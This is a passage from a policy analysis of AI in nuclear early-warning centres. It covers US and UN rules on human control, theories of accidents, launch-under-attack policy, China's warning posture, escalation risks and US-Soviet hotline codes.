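*American law.* Congress declared in section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025 that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", as quoted in the Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*. The safeguards include the validation of orders and the need for positive human action to carry out a president's decision. *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws, gives the section's title as a "sense of Congress", which is how lawmakers express an opinion. Encode, a campaign group that helped develop the provision, says in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that it allows AI in early warning.

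The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not clearly define them. A separate policy on nuclear weapons is more relevant to early warning. Mondaq's *Lawmakers Advance AI Provisions in Must-Pass Defense Bill* describes it as keeping a human in the loop for critical actions that "inform and implement" the president's decisions. A missile warning informs such a decision, so the policy should apply to it. However, the policy could still allow a crew member's only role to be pressing a button to approve the AI's conclusion.

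*The bill for fiscal year 2027.* The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft would add a ban on using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It would also set testing criteria for autonomous weapons and military AI, require ways for people to intervene, and create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The Pentagon's operational test office would have to check that systems work in realistic conditions, although the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. On 8 December, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a text negotiated with the House. An inspector should check which of these provisions survived and whether they cover software that only detects and sorts missiles.

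The United States launched a voluntary political declaration on military AI in 2023. Countries that endorse it commit to testing military AI throughout its life and training its users to guard against automation bias. Both commitments suit a warning centre. The first version, from February 2023, also called for human control over actions critical to "informing and executing" nuclear decisions, but the version that countries have endorsed since November 2023 leaves this out.

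On 16 November 2024 the United States and China affirmed the need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their statement does not cover early warning. Britain and France have gone further, promising human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" such decisions.

*United Nations resolutions.* The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on military AI, 79/239, in December 2024, according to UNODA's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), resolution 80/23, followed a year later and demands human control and oversight of NC3 systems as a whole. The American definition of NC3 includes early warning, so this is the broadest of the adopted texts. It also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies explaining how they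 will put this control into practice.

General Assembly resolutions are not legally binding, and RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2026) reports that every nuclear-weapon state either opposed this one or abstained. The United Nations recorded 118 votes in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions, with the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea among the opponents. The Assembly put the subject on its agenda again for the session that began in 2026.

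None of these adopted texts sets a maximum rate of false alarms or misses. Su and colleagues found broad agreement on human control of nuclear decisions, but countries have not yet defined which actions this principle covers. An inspector applying it to a warning centre will therefore have to ask who makes each judgement, what evidence that person sees besides the AI's verdict, and how much time there is to reject that verdict.

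### Can discipline prevent every disaster?

Even good audits and rules may not prevent every serious accident. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however hard people try to prevent them. These systems are complex, so small faults can combine in ways nobody foresaw. They are also *tightly coupled*, which means one step follows another so quickly that people have little time to intervene. Each extra safeguard also adds parts that can fail or interact.

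Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, took a more hopeful view after studying aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They described these as *high-reliability organisations*, which did dangerous work with very few serious accidents. Leaders put safety first, staff trained constantly, people backed each other up, and those closest to a problem had the authority to act on it.

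NORAD's history offers evidence for both views. In June 1980 several small weaknesses combined to put bomber crews on alert within minutes, as Perrow's theory would predict. Bowsher also told Congress that the software's functions were so poorly separated that changing it was very difficult. But GAO traced the failures to ordinary weaknesses that NORAD could repair, and disciplined crews made up for bad equipment by recognising the false attacks in time.

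Scott Sagan compared the two theories with the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and concluded that the many near-accidents fitted Perrow's theory better. Defenders of high reliability theory can answer that somebody stopped each of those accidents. The absence of an accidental nuclear war does not settle the matter, because even with a 1 per cent risk every year, there would be about a 52 per cent chance of getting through 65 years without one.

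Near misses offer a better test. If disciplined organisations learn as the Berkeley researchers expect, repaired faults should stay repaired and near misses should become rarer. If Perrow is right, new combinations of faults will keep replacing the old ones. We cannot tell from the public record which is right, because GAO's 1985 testimony did not count the false events or give their causes. A centre that logs every near miss and its causes could see after some years which pattern it has.

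AI could make a warning centre harder to run reliably. Crews on an aircraft carrier learn from years of experience with much the same equipment, but a warning centre's AI model may change every few months, making some of its crew's experience out of date. Software that merges many sources also creates more ways for faults to interact. But if AI helps a crew reach a sound judgement sooner, it can leave more time to correct a mistake, provided leaders do not use that time to act faster.

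Perrow's theory supports cutting connections and allowing more time, while the Berkeley research supports training, open reporting and backup. An inspector can recommend both kinds of repair, but should check what each new safeguard could break. For example, a program that automatically corrects outgoing messages could turn a true warning into a false one, but a display that only shows the messages cannot corrupt them.

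## Limiting the harm of an error nobody catches

Even a well-run centre may one day pass on a false alarm that nobody recognises. The harm then depends on whether leaders are prepared to fire before any warhead has landed. Firing on warning alone would start a nuclear war, because nobody can call back a ballistic missile. Leaders who wait for an explosion will find out after a frightening half hour that there was no attack.

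### Who can launch under attack, and why

In 1979, the United States adopted launch under attack, the option of firing before an enemy's warheads land, according to *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Cefalu and colleagues, 2023). Planners feared that a Soviet surprise attack could destroy command posts and the Minuteman missiles in their silos, leaving the United States unable to retaliate.

The Minuteman force therefore had to be able to launch within 30 minutes of a reliable warning. The launch sequence takes at least five minutes, which leaves at most 25 for detecting the attack, assessing it, reaching the president and deciding. In Blair's schedule, the president has about seven of those minutes.

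Russia's published nuclear policy allows a launch once the government has reliable data that ballistic missiles are heading for Russia. Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines, and France keeps its on submarines and aircraft, so neither has missiles in silos that it must fire quickly or lose.

The main argument for the option is that it deters an enemy from attacking the silos, because the enemy cannot be sure the missiles will still be in them. In their study for the research institute IDA, Chambers and colleagues argue that a credible ability to fire promptly complicates an enemy's planning and so makes a nuclear attack less likely. They think the urgency of a decision depends on whether waiting would remove an option.

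### The argument for waiting

Falcone and colleagues want to replace launch under attack with "decide under attack", an idea from James Winnefeld, a retired admiral who once commanded NORAD. After a warning, the president could order a strike to be carried out later and cancel it if the warning proved false. The case for this policy depends on five claims, and there is a counterargument to each.

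*A president cannot be sure in time that a warning is real.* Falcone and colleagues point to cyberattacks, software trained on simulations, and operators who trust the software too much. Software trained mostly on Russian and Chinese missiles might, for example, misclassify a new North Korean one. Defenders of the warning system can reply that crews have caught every known false alarm and that two kinds of sensor must confirm an attack. That record is reassuring about errors that working sensors contradict, but it is little evidence that crews would catch a false alarm that appears on both kinds of sensor.

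*Having the option creates pressure to use it.* According to the Council on Foreign Relations explainer *Who Can Start Nuclear War?*, defenders of the present policy answer that nothing requires a president to launch on warning. The Biden administration confirmed in 2022 that presidents need not rely on launch under attack. Falcone and colleagues respond that a president who holds back still has to make that choice within minutes and may suffer politically for seeming indecisive.

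Leaders' rehearsals probably matter too. In October 1977 President Carter joined a simulated missile attack conference about a surprise nuclear strike, and he may have authorised a retaliatory launch in the exercise, according to documents that the National Security Archive published in 2024. Exercises could also include false alarms, so that presidents practise waiting.

*Enough weapons would survive.* Falcone and colleagues cite simulations by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which hundreds of Minuteman missiles survived a first strike. They also cite an analysis finding that the United States would have more warheads per remaining target after a Russian attack than before it, partly because many Russian silos would then be empty.

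The number of surviving silos depends heavily on how well the attacker's weapons work. Suppose an attacker aims two warheads at each of 400 silos, and each warhead independently has a chance k of destroying its target. The number left is 400 × (1 − k)². That gives 196 missiles if k is 30 per cent, 100 if it is 50 per cent and only 16 if it is 80 per cent. A country with hundreds of warheads on submarines at sea could retaliate even in the last case, though this might not hold if an enemy learned to find the submarines.

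The first warheads might kill the president or cut communications before anyone could order retaliation. Decide under attack is meant to solve this by sending a delayed order before they land. But if a false warning led to such an order and communications then failed, nobody could cancel the strike. Falcone and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem and answer that the delay and other means of communication would make a mistaken launch less likely.

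A government adopting this policy should order its forces to fire only after sensors confirm nuclear explosions, so that a false alarm followed by silence does not start a war. If the forces were instead told to fire unless someone cancels, a broken radio link could start one. Waiting for confirmation does require the government to keep the sensors and their links working during an attack.

*Enemies would still be deterred.* Supporters of prompt launch doubt this, for the reasons Chambers and colleagues give. Falcone and colleagues argue that delay could even strengthen deterrence, because an enemy would gain less by launching an attack while confusing the president.

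Neither side can measure the effect on deterrence. Suppose launch under attack lowers the yearly chance of a nuclear attack from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, preventing one attack every 2,000 years on average. If it caused more than one mistaken launch in that time, it would start more nuclear wars than it prevented. Sixty-five years without either event is too short a record to show which rate is higher.

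### What a mistake costs each way

Once a warning has arrived, the choice resembles the one about thresholds. Let P be the probability that the warning is real, W the harm of starting a nuclear war by mistake and L what a country loses by waiting through a real attack. Firing at once has the lower expected cost only when

P × L > (1 − P) × W

L covers the weapons lost on the ground, any loss of control over the rest, and any later enemy strikes that a prompt launch might have prevented. It excludes the damage from warheads already in flight, because firing back cannot stop them.

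In the earlier crisis example, a warning from both satellites and radars was real about 99 per cent of the time if their errors were independent. Firing at once would then make sense if L were more than about 1 per cent of W. With a small shared cause of error, the warning was real only 64 per cent of the time, and L would have to be more than half of W. A fault that links the two channels can therefore change which decision is right, even though the screens look the same.

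Secure submarines make L much smaller, so a country that has them can more safely wait. A country whose whole force is at bases the enemy can find has more reason to risk starting a war by mistake, even though it would suffer just as much from one.

### China's move towards counterstrike on warning

China has long relied on a small nuclear force that could survive an attack and then retaliate, but it is now building the means to respond sooner. Richter and Tom cite a Pentagon assessment from December 2025 that China has large radars and infrared satellites to detect incoming ICBMs in time to launch a counterstrike before the first warhead explodes. This "early warning counterstrike" is a form of launch under attack.

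China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first. If it fired because of a false alarm, it would break that promise without meaning to, so the policy depends on reliable warning.

Richter and Tom judge that China probably does not require two kinds of sensor to confirm an attack, although it now has both. Their evidence is mostly published research. Chinese military researchers have worked on systems that combine measurements from several sensors into one assessment, often with machine learning. One such study came from researchers associated with a missile test complex in Xinjiang. Several Chinese analysts expect AI to tell real alarms from false ones and to give leaders more time.

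A combined verdict can keep the system working if one sensor fails, but officers short of time might accept it without checking what each sensor detected. Richter and Tom acknowledge that research papers are weak evidence of what the crews' rules require, because the tools studied may only advise commanders. They would be more confident that China had such a safeguard if they found separate software for each type of sensor or more discussion of false alarms among its leaders. They also think China is unlikely to have automated retaliation.

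### Precautions that look like preparation

Waiting is safer if a government's forces can survive an attack, so it may respond to a warning by sending bombers to other airfields or getting command aircraft into the air. False alarms in 1979 and 1980 set off such steps within minutes. A country about to attack would also want to protect its bombers, so the other side may be unable to tell a precaution from preparation for an attack.

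Suppose a country always disperses its bombers before an attack but does so on only one ordinary day in 1,000. An opponent who sees the bombers leave should then consider an attack about 1,000 times as likely as before. That would raise the prior from 1 in 10 million, used earlier for the quiet period, to 1 in 10,000, used for the crisis.

The error can then grow in steps:

1. A false alarm leads country A to disperse its bombers.
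2. Country B sees them leave and raises the alert level of its own missiles.
3. Country A detects that alert and takes it as confirmation of the original alarm.
4. Country A takes a further step, which country B also sees.

The confirmation in step 3 is worthless because country A's own reaction caused it. Staff who assess the other side's alert level therefore need a timestamped log of what their own forces have done since the alarm, so they can tell which side acted first.

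The known false alarms did not go this far. The National Security Archive records that the Soviet leadership complained to Washington after the November 1979 alarm, a much milder response than raising an alert. The same bomber movements could have worried Moscow more during a war scare.

Keeping the bombers on the ground is also dangerous, because a real attack could destroy them. Falcone and colleagues suggest readying the submarines and land-based missiles first and leaving the bombers where they are, to limit escalation if the warning is false. A president who was more confident in the warning and worried about losing the other weapons could then order the bombers to take off. An inspector can list every action that each level of warning triggers automatically, and note whether the other side could see it and how quickly the crews could undo it.

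### Messages between governments

A government can also tell the other side what is happening. In September 1976 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on six coded messages for the hotline, the direct teletype link between Washington and Moscow. Each message was the word "ATOM" and a number standing for a longer text both sides already had. The agreement took effect in March 1977 and may have stayed entirely secret until the Carter presidential library released it in 2013, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). The agreement's text appears in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Communications Between the US and USSR In Time of Crisis*.

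| Code | Situation | What the receiving side had to do |
|---|---|---|
| 111 | An accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that may involve a nuclear explosion | Send information as it saw fit |
| 222 | Warning systems have detected unidentified objects | Send what it knew urgently |
| 333 | Someone or something is interfering with warning systems or their communications | Send what it knew urgently |
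| 444 | A missile without a nuclear weapon has gone off course and may leave the country | Send information as it saw fit |
| 555 | The sender has detected an unexplained nuclear incident and wants an explanation | Send what it knew urgently |
| 666 | An unexplained nuclear incident has happened on the sender's side | Send information as it saw fit |

The codes were meant to save time. Without them, a two- or three-sentence message approved by the president could reach Moscow within five minutes, and translating an incoming message had usually taken about ten. A question and its answer would therefore take at least 15 minutes, plus the time the other side needed to find out what had happened. The other side could read a coded question almost instantly, but a detailed answer would still need translating. The exchange might be fast enough for an alarm about an ICBM, but not for one about a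 missile from a nearby submarine.

An attacker could also lie. A government would deny a launch during a false alarm and probably during a surprise attack too, so a denial alone should hardly change the crew's estimate of the chance of an attack. A message helps more if the crew can check it. For example, if the other side reports that a test missile left a named site at 04:10 and veered east, the crew can compare that report with the radar track.

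Notice given before a launch is better still, because nobody has to write or translate it during an alarm. Under a 1988 agreement, Washington and Moscow give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches, including the launch and impact areas. Such notice helps only if it reaches the people watching the screens. Norway told Russia in advance about a research rocket it launched in January 1995, but the Russian radar crews did not know, and their alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin.

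The United States and China are setting up a channel for incidents involving AI. On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Washington had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026), an Associated Press report. Six days later, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, both governments announced they would create one. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) adds that they planned a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. China confirmed the AI channel through its state news agency, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

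The next step was a dialogue in Shenzhen in November, which was to cover the alert channel and the sharing of testing methods (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After Trump and Xi met there, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That rule would still allow a launch that a president ordered because of an AI's false alarm.

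None of these announcements mentions missile warning. To use the channel during a false alarm, a government would have to know that AI had caused the alarm. Four months after the false alarm of November 1979, NORAD's investigators still could not say whether a person or a computer was to blame. The 1976 codes avoided this difficulty because a crew could report unidentified objects or interference with its sensors without knowing the cause.
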